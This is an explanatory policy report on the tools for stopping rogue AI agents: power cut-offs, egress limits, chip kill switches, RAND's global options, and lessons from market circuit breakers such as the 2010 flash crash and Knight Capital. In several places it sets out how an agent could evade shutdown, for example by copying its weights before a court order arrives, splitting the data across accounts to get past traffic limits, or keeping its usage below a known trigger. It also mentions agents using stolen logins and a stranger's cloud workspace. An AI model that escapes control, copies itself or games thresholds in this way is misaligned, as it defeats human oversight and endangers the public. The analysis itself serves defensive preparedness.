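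Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that American electricity law would slow a shutdown because lawmakers never expected anyone to need to disconnect an industrial site urgently over what its computers were doing thousands of miles away. The Energy Secretary's main emergency power, for instance, is to order temporary connections, generation and delivery of electricity, which helps maintain supply rather than cut it. Officials might eventually get a court order, but the agent could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime.

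The legal gap may matter less in practice than the study suggests. In June the Commerce Department stretched export law to withdraw Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic obeyed within hours. A utility might also obey an order of doubtful legality. According to the study, officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles if civilisation were at stake. But backup generators would keep running even if the order were legal, so new legislation alone wouldn't make a grid cut-off work.

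Officials can often shut down a facility more effectively from inside the building than by disconnecting it from the grid. Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off control, partly to protect firefighters, that also disconnects the batteries. Someone has to be in the building to press it, so officials need either the operator's help or a court order and police officers to get in.

### How quickly an agent could leave

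The study covers only authority within the United States and only agents that can't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device. They say pulling the plug is unlikely to work on an agent that moves faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

How fast an agent can move depends on what it has to take with it. In July, the models behind the agents stayed on OpenAI's machines. An agent can escape a shutdown of its developer's machines by copying the model weights or switching to another model.

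Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying them over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes, so ten copies could be finished before a court order that arrived after 24 hours. If the data centre limited outbound traffic to 10 megabits per second, a single copy would take more than nine days. Anthropic introduced limits on outbound traffic in 2025 to protect its own weights. A developer that licenses weights to other firms could require the same limits in the contract, although an agent might get round them by splitting the data among many accounts.

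Once a model's weights have left the developer's systems, the developer can't stop the copies, just as it couldn't if it had published the weights. In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that people can use and modify open models without anyone monitoring them. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

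### Switches inside the chips

Every copy of an agent needs chips to run, and a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* reports that researchers from universities and companies, including OpenAI, have therefore proposed controlling AI through this hardware. They argue that authorities can detect, count and restrict access to these chips much more easily than they can with software.

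The most direct way to cut off chips is to disable them remotely. Each chip would need a network connection to receive a signed stop command, and a component that agents can't alter to check the signature. An agent could still block the command by cutting the connection. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, said in 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and shouldn't have any.

An expiring licence avoids that problem, because the chip stops unless it receives a new licence. This requires a tamper-proof clock or a counter of completed operations. Intel has sold server processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence, so part of the technology exists, but AI chips that stop working without regular renewal remain a proposal. A shorter licence period allows a faster response. With 30-day licences that expire on different days, the average chip would keep running for another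 15 days after renewals stopped.

A location check can show whether a chip is where its owner claims, which helps officials find machines but doesn't shut them down. A trusted server sends the chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so an answer that arrives 5 milliseconds after the question was sent must have come from within 500 kilometres. A chip can delay its answer to seem further away, but it can't seem closer unless someone steals its key. In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it had built location software that customers could choose to install. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress that year, would require location checks on exported advanced chips.

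Companies can also quarantine their own agents. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports that in September 2026 Nvidia launched Sentry, a product meant to monitor agents and isolate those that go outside their boundaries. Sentry can help a deployer that wants to stop its agents, but it doesn't let a government stop them if the deployer refuses.

For government use, someone would have to hold the keys that authorise a stop. The chip maker could act fastest, but if it were the only holder, a thief would need to steal only one key. Suppose each holder has a 2% chance per year of losing its key to a thief and a 90% chance of being reachable within an hour. If five organisations each held a key and any three could authorise a stop together, they could respond within the hour 99% of the time, and the yearly chance of a thief getting three keys would be about one in 13,000. Both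 figures are better than a single holder's, but they assume that the holders fail independently. If all five stored their keys in the same kind of device, one flaw could expose them all.

The harm that stolen keys could do depends on the method. An attacker with the keys for remote disabling could shut down computers all over the world, while an agent with the keys for signing licences could renew its own and keep running after the authorities had tried to stop it. Mistakes could also do harm. If an error stopped a million chips for eight hours, customers would lose $24m worth of computing at a rental price of $3 per chip per hour, before counting the harm to hospitals or payment systems. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes a general objection of this kind to compulsory switches. The objection is most convincing against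 a master key that works on every chip of one make.

Foreign governments may also refuse to buy chips that Washington could turn off. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in a chip made for the Chinese market.

Old chips without a switch would remain a problem for years. If the world's computing power doubled every year and every new chip had a switch, the old chips would provide only an eighth of the total after three years. But unless some had worn out, they would still provide as much computing power as they did at the start.

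### Options against an AI that has spread worldwide

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND study, examines three options the United States might try alone and at short notice if copies of a rogue AI were already running worldwide and threatening people on a large scale. Vermeer finds all three unreliable.

One way to disable an AI's hardware is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics. Vermeer estimates that it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Even then, a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside by a factor of ten, and data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings. The pulse could also cripple the power and communications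 that people need to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but it would disrupt finance, public safety and industrial control systems. The easiest target is probably the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. It depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States. If all the servers stopped, stored copies of their records would keep most names working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Withdrawing the routes that carry traffic between networks would be more thorough, but it would require control of nearly all the largest network providers, most of which are probably based abroad.

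Cutting every physical connection is infeasible, since there are more than 1,000 internet exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of traffic. But this would only slow the AI's spread, and people would still have to remove the existing copies without using the internet to coordinate.

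The third option is to release other AI tools. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, while "hunter/killer" programs would find and delete it. Vermeer considers these tools relatively more likely to work but highly speculative. A tool strong enough to beat the rogue AI might itself escape human control.

He calls the analysis preliminary, and it deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres. But he adds that when officials can identify specific targets and don't need a global effect, they would probably do better with a less destructive measure, such as cutting power to a cluster of data centres or a region. This supports the Brown study's choice of scenario. A power cut is useful against an agent that its developer can't stop but that still runs at a few known sites.

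*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. The impossible cases call for investing beforehand in resilience measures that limit what an AI can attack, such as keeping a water plant's controls off the internet. These measures help even if every form of shutdown fails.

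### How the lever loses reach

Cutting power makes little sense as a response to gradual erosion. If a bank's loan officer stops reading her agent's proposals, cutting power to the data centre would shut down hundreds of other tenants and wouldn't make her read them. A regulator could instead require a large data centre to keep an accurate record of which customer rents which machines and to name someone who can be reached at night. A utility could ask for the same information before connecting a new site. Operators could also suspend one customer's machines for breaking its contract, which would keep the procedure in regular use.

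These measures work best while agents run at large sites. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that can run one are smaller, more numerous and less visible. A server with eight advanced chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so a utility can't distinguish it from the equipment in a small shop.

Suppose one such server can run 50 agents. Then 70,000 agents need 1,400 servers, which together draw about 14 megawatts and would fit in a single data centre, where one order can stop them all. If the servers are spread across 1,400 offices and officials can reach 100 offices a day, shutting them all down takes two weeks. If a third of the offices are abroad, about 23,000 agents are beyond the officials' reach.

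Each move of an agent to a smaller or foreign site may have an ordinary reason, such as cheaper electricity or a customer who wants data kept nearby. Openly released weights make these moves easier because deployers don't need the developer's permission. As with a register of agents, the regulator should track the share of agents it can't reach, for instance by asking a random sample of deployers where they host their agents.

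Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch is nearly impossible to build today and compared it to shutting down the internet globally. He advises companies to control their own agents and defend their systems against everyone else's. This is good advice for a company, but it doesn't cover the firm in the Brown scenario, which thinks it is controlling its agent.

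### Before anyone pulls the plug

In a sudden break, the best way to stop many copies at once is normally for the developer to shut them down, because this reaches every copy it hosts and leaves other tenants' computers running. Cutting off whole facilities becomes the only way left to do this when the developer can't or won't act, the credentials are unknown or too numerous to revoke, and the copies are still in a few known buildings. Stolen or licensed weights running in a rented data hall would meet the last condition and could meet the others. Facility cut-offs wouldn't work for published weights running on thousands of private servers, because no single building holds enough of the copies.

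The opportunity to cut off an agent may last only hours. Suppose that unprepared officials need 6 hours to find the building, 24 to get a court order and 4 to shut off the backup power, a total of 34. An agent copying one terabyte at one gigabit per second could finish 15 copies in that time. If officials had a list of sites, a judge on call and an operator who had practised, the steps might take 5 hours, enough for two copies. With outbound traffic limited to 10 megabits per second, the agent couldn't finish even one.

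Officials should cut the network connections before the power, so that an agent can't copy itself or attack others while the generators are still running. This order also preserves evidence in the machines' memory. Officials can then cut the backup power and the grid supply together. An operator that has wired each customer's machines separately can spare the rest of the building. A hospital that rents space there still needs somewhere else to run its systems in case the whole building is cut off.

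Cutting off power, networks or chips helps only if someone decides to do it. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly, and that governments improve information sharing, including by tracking computing resources. According to Axios, OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These would remove the human delay only at sites that OpenAI controls.

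Officials can rehearse their part too. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which a simulated committee of the US National Security Council had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such an exercise lets participants practise the decision, but it can't show whether a particular data centre's generators will stop. According to Colgan and colleagues, current policy proposals also concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

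China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The listing gives officials a reason to prepare, but someone still has to check that power, networks and chips can be cut off in practice.

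## Automatic halts in financial markets

Stock and futures exchanges can stop thousands of trading programs at once, within seconds and without asking their owners. Most of these programs are much simpler than AI agents, but like agents, they act without a human approving each step, and some have failed and caused large losses. Exchanges have used automatic halts often enough to show where they work and where they go wrong. AI kill switches don't yet have a comparable record.

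### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

At 2:32 pm on 6 May 2010, a US fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1bn. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index and trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster when volume rose.

By 2:45:28 the price had fallen 5.1%. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. CME's computers then paused trading for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes most of these figures from the final report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

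The pause guarded against stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. One sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) explains that CME's software pauses trading when waiting stop-loss orders would otherwise move the E-mini's price more than 6 points beyond its last level. CME's chairman, Duffy (2010), told the Senate that the price had dropped 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second just before the pause.

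The program that had started the trouble kept selling after the pause. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the rest by about 2:51, while prices were recovering. The pause also didn't cover shares, which trade elsewhere. Many shares kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. In June the SEC approved a rule to halt a stock for five minutes on all US exchanges if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

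### Knight Capital's lost $460m

Two years later, these halts could only partly contain a failure in a single broker's software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that told Power Peg when an order had been filled, and nobody tested whether the function still worked. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on only seven of eight servers. The new code reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg.

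When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began resending orders that it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It had bought about $3.5bn of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15bn of shares that it didn't own. Knight lost more than $460m getting out of these positions.

From 8:01 am, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw positions building up in an account with a $2m limit. The monitoring tool didn't display the limit and couldn't stop orders. Knight also had no rule on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers tried to repair it while it was trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to fail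 in the same way.

If the $2m limit had stopped orders automatically, Knight would have reached it in less than a second, because it accumulated $6.65bn of positions in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5m a second. At the same rate of loss, about 7% of the position, it would have lost around $140,000. The real figure would have been somewhat higher, because some orders would already have been on their way. The account also held positions from other sources, so an automatic stop might sometimes have interrupted healthy business, but many such interruptions could have cost Knight less than the $460m it lost.

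SEC chair Mary Schapiro said the new halts in individual stocks had helped limit the episode's impact, according to CMS's *SEC* (2012). But price was a poor measure of this failure, because Knight was sending bad orders in 154 stocks and the SEC counted only 37 that moved more than 10%. A limit on Knight's own orders would have caught the bad orders in all 154. Exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, according to IEEE Spectrum's *“Technology Issue” Roils Stock Market*, so Knight had to absorb nearly all the rest.

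### What brokers and algorithms must have

Knight was already subject to the SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, which was meant to prevent this. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, as well as orders that look like mistakes or duplicates. Brokers must review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

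The Knight case was the first that the SEC brought under the rule. Knight agreed to pay $12m without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). That is less than 3% of what the failure had already cost the firm, so brokers probably learned more from the loss than from the penalty.

The European Union's main law on securities trading, MiFID II, has applied since January 2018 and is more specific about software. A firm must give each trading algorithm a code that stays the same over time, and its reports to regulators must show which algorithm or person decided on a trade. It must also know which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Exchanges can insist on this information because they control access to trading, whereas no service has to ask for Estonia's agent code.

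The EU rules also require "kill functionality", which lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on every exchange it uses. Exchanges must have a similar power over their members' orders, for example when a firm can't cancel them itself. A firm's monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, and the firm must assess its systems every year. Since a 2024 revision, national regulators can step in if an exchange fails to halt disorderly trading.

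A switch that cancels unfilled orders doesn't reverse completed trades. If Knight's staff had used one after 20 minutes, they would have prevented the remaining 25 minutes of trades but would still have owned everything the router had bought. They would also have had to decide to use it, and they spent the morning looking for the cause.

### 1,278 halts in one morning

By 2015, US exchanges had replaced the first single-stock rule with Limit Up-Limit Down, which blocks trades too far above or below a stock's recent average price and pauses trading if the price stays at that limit. Its hardest test came on 24 August 2015, during a worldwide sell-off that began with fears about China's economy.

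The E-mini fell to its limit of 5% below Friday's close, and CME paused it from 9:25 until the stock market opened at 9:30. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opened its shares slowly, partly by hand. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the summary of an SEC staff study, reports that the NYSE had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35.

This caused trouble for exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade like a company's and should be worth about as much as the investments inside them. Traders normally keep the share price close to the value of the investments by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning they couldn't be sure what many of the investments were worth, and fund prices plunged. An SEC official quoted in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* said that computers halted trading 1,278 times that day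 and that exchange-traded products accounted for more than 80% of the halts. An exchange executive gave a higher count, 1,529, in Markets Media's *Exchanges Plan Erroneous Revamp* (2016).

Restarting trading was harder than stopping it. The ICI, which represents American investment funds, argued that the halts had worked but that the exchanges had failed to coordinate their rules for reopening. One exchange, NYSE Arca, restarted trading with an auction but kept the new price within a fixed range of the last one. If a fund had last traded at an absurdly low price, this safeguard could slow its return to a sensible one. The ICI had an interest in blaming the exchanges instead of the funds. But Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, also found causes outside the funds' design, namely a jump in trading volume and a shortage of traders willing to take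 the other side.

Meanwhile, the market-wide halt didn't start, because it requires the S&P 500 to fall 7% from the previous close and the published index fell only 5.2%. That figure was low partly because the index still used Friday's prices for NYSE stocks that hadn't opened. A large fund that tracks the index fell 7.8%, and its holdings fell 8% at live prices. A halt can therefore fail to start because its trigger uses out-of-date prices, even when the mechanism itself works.

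The SEC (2017) has since approved a change that keeps a stock paused until its home exchange reopens it, so other venues no longer restart trading on their own. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* describes wider price ranges at reopening and automatic extensions of a halt. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) made Limit Up-Limit Down permanent, nine years after the flash crash.

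### Why exchanges can act in seconds

On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's responders began stopping their agents about five and a half hours after an alert. In 2010, CME's computers paused trading in a contract within a second of a sharp price fall, because no one had to make a decision. The exchange had set the trigger in advance and applied it to a price its computers already had. All trading in the contract went through those computers, so a single pause applied to every trader. Members had accepted such pauses as a condition of trading, so the exchange did not have to negotiate or wait for a court order.

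The procedure for resuming is just as important to the speed. An official who orders a model off without knowing how it will come back on has good reason to hesitate, whereas a five-second pause ends by itself. The main halts look like this:

| Halt | Trigger | How long it lasts | How trading resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CME's pause in 2010 | Stop-loss orders would carry the price too far | 5 seconds on 6 May | Automatically |
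| One US stock | The price stays at the edge of its permitted range for 15 seconds | 5 minutes, longer if needed | Auction at the home exchange |
| All US stocks | S&P 500 down 7% or 13% before 3:25 pm | 15 minutes | New opening auctions |
| All US stocks | S&P 500 down 20% | Rest of the day | Next trading day |

CME still uses short pauses, now called Velocity Logic. Topstep Brokerage's *CME Velocity Logic* describes pauses of typically 2 to 10 seconds, during which the exchange cancels the aggressive orders that triggered them. Exchanges must also take part in regular tests of the market-wide halt, but the AI Kill Switch Act has no similar testing requirement.

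Fixed triggers have to be set carefully. Economists at the SEC found that single-stock halts were much more common in the category that contains smaller companies, even though the rules already allowed those stocks wider price ranges. AI agents differ from each other more than stocks do, so a single threshold would halt some constantly and others never.

### Do halts calm traders or frighten them?

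The exchange itself, CME Group (2010), makes the strongest claim for the five-second pause, saying that it gave traders time to enter orders and that this led to the rally. The timing is consistent with this, and CFTC staff noted that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal afterwards, according to FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting of Joint Advisory Committee*. Kirilenko and colleagues also recommend short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening. But we can't know what would have happened without the pause, and buyers might have returned anyway because prices were so low.

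Halts looked less effective in December 2018, when CME paused share-index futures several times, for 10 seconds each, and prices still fell hard. CME said the pauses had prevented even harder falls (investingLive, *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures*, 2018). That may be true, but CME could say the same after almost any fall, so its statement is weak evidence that the pauses helped.

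A halt can also increase selling before it starts. If the market is down 6.5% and trading halts at 7%, someone who needs cash today has a reason to sell immediately. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model how it could increase volatility.

The most famous example is from China, where new rules in January 2016 halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Falling prices triggered the halts on the first day, according to The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. On 7 January, the market reopened after the first halt and hit the 7% limit within minutes, and the authorities dropped the system that night. It's hard to separate the magnet effect from ordinary panic, but traders who had just seen one halt had reason to fear the next.

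Research on other markets is mixed. A 2003 study of Taiwan found that prices sped up as they approached the upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower one. A 2007 study found no magnet effect in Spain, where a stock that reached its limit went into a short auction. American exchanges reviewed the four market-wide halts of March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and also found no significant magnet effect. The index still closed more than 7% down on three of those four days, as would be expected when prices are responding to real bad news.

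The difference probably lies in what traders expect after the limit is reached. A seller who can trade again in five minutes has little reason to rush, while one who may have to wait until tomorrow has good reason to sell before the halt. For AI agents, this favours short pauses with a known end. If a cloud provider shut customers out for a week whenever usage looked suspicious, deployers would hurry to finish their jobs at the first rumour of trouble. An agent that knew the threshold might also keep its usage below it.

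### Falls too slow to stop trading

The market-wide halt compares today's price with yesterday's, so a market that falls 1% a day never triggers it, although it loses 45% of its value in 60 trading days. Not halting is usually right, because the fall may reflect bad news, and a halt would only keep people from selling. But a slow manipulation of the price would not trigger the halt either.

Trading can also become concentrated in one broker without triggering a halt, because a broker can grow large without making a single unusual trade. In 2011 and 2012, Knight handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. An error in the systems of a broker that size affects far more people than the same error at a small one.

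A regulatory lever can weaken in the same gradual way. According to the preliminary CFTC and SEC report, the NYSE's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79.1% in 2005 to 25.1% in 2009. Its mechanism for slowing trading in volatile stocks worked as before but covered a shrinking part of the market. Some observers thought these slowdowns made matters worse on 6 May 2010 by sending orders to other venues with fewer buyers. Others thought they attracted buyers, and the report left the question open.

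Surveillance and audits have to find such changes, and they are slower than halts. In 2010 the SEC often needed weeks just to compile the data needed to identify large traders. That year it proposed a combined record of all orders. It adopted the rule in 2012, but brokers began reporting only in 2020. Outside researchers can help, but Kirilenko and colleagues say that the CFTC closed academic access to the relevant data after the team published its first results.

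Knight also shows that an audit can miss problems. Its compliance staff mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the order router failed. They were still adding important systems to the list almost a year after the deadline. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5m because a desk kept trading on test data, and it fixed that error without checking for similar ones. The chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that it complied, and he didn't notice the difference. If a regulator of AI agents relies on annual reviews, it should test the controls itself, for instance by sending a harmless order or command that they ought to block.

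### Where AI agents have to pass through one door

E-mini futures trade only on CME, so a program that CME shuts out can't trade them anywhere. An AI agent that loses access to one website can try another. OpenAI's agents used a package store, stolen logins and a stranger's cloud workspace in the same month. The analogy with exchanges therefore holds only where many agents depend on one service.

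| Service | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model's hosting service | Every further step of agents that run on the model | Copies of the weights elsewhere, and the developer's internal runs if the halt covers only customers |
| Payment network | Purchases and transfers through that network | Harm that costs nothing, and payments by other routes |
| Cloud provider | An account's machines or their outbound traffic | Machines at other providers and on private premises |

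The service that hosts the model is the closest equivalent to an exchange, because an agent needs a new answer from its model for nearly every step. OpenAI's monitor for Astra's customers already stops single tasks automatically, and the host could also automatically stop an account or a whole model. The cloud provider can act even if the deployer won't, as Modal did when it locked OpenAI's agents out of a customer's workspace.

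Payment networks are the easiest place to copy a market halt, because they can measure money as exactly as an exchange measures prices. Suppose a company's purchasing agents normally spend $10,000 every five minutes, and the network blocks their payments once they spend $100,000 within five minutes. If a fault makes the agents spend $100,000 a minute, the block takes effect within a minute. But if they overspend by only 10%, they waste $288,000 a day, or about $105m a year, without reaching the limit, and an accountant would have to find the loss.

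Outside financial markets it is less clear what to measure, because no single number summarises what AI agents are doing as a price does for thousands of traders. A hosting service could count blocked actions or attempts to reach forbidden addresses, but an agent that breaks into a server with a valid login may not increase either count.

Halts also work in markets because they give buyers time to notice that prices are low and to buy out of self-interest, as happened when CME paused trading. This may not carry over to AI agents, because no such group steps in to correct a defecting agent during a pause, so the agent may resume what it was doing. Exchanges can also cancel some trades made at absurd prices, and a payment network can often reverse a payment, but nobody can take back stolen data.

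A restart therefore needs the same precautions as a switch to a fallback model. A host could bring the agents back a few at a time, beginning with those that run hospitals and other essential services. Providers should also follow one timetable for the restart. On 24 August 2015 each exchange had a reasonable plan for its own stocks, but the plans didn't fit together. If a delivery company's agents come back before those of the warehouse that supplies it, they may take an hour without replies to mean that the warehouse is empty, and reorder everything from another supplier.
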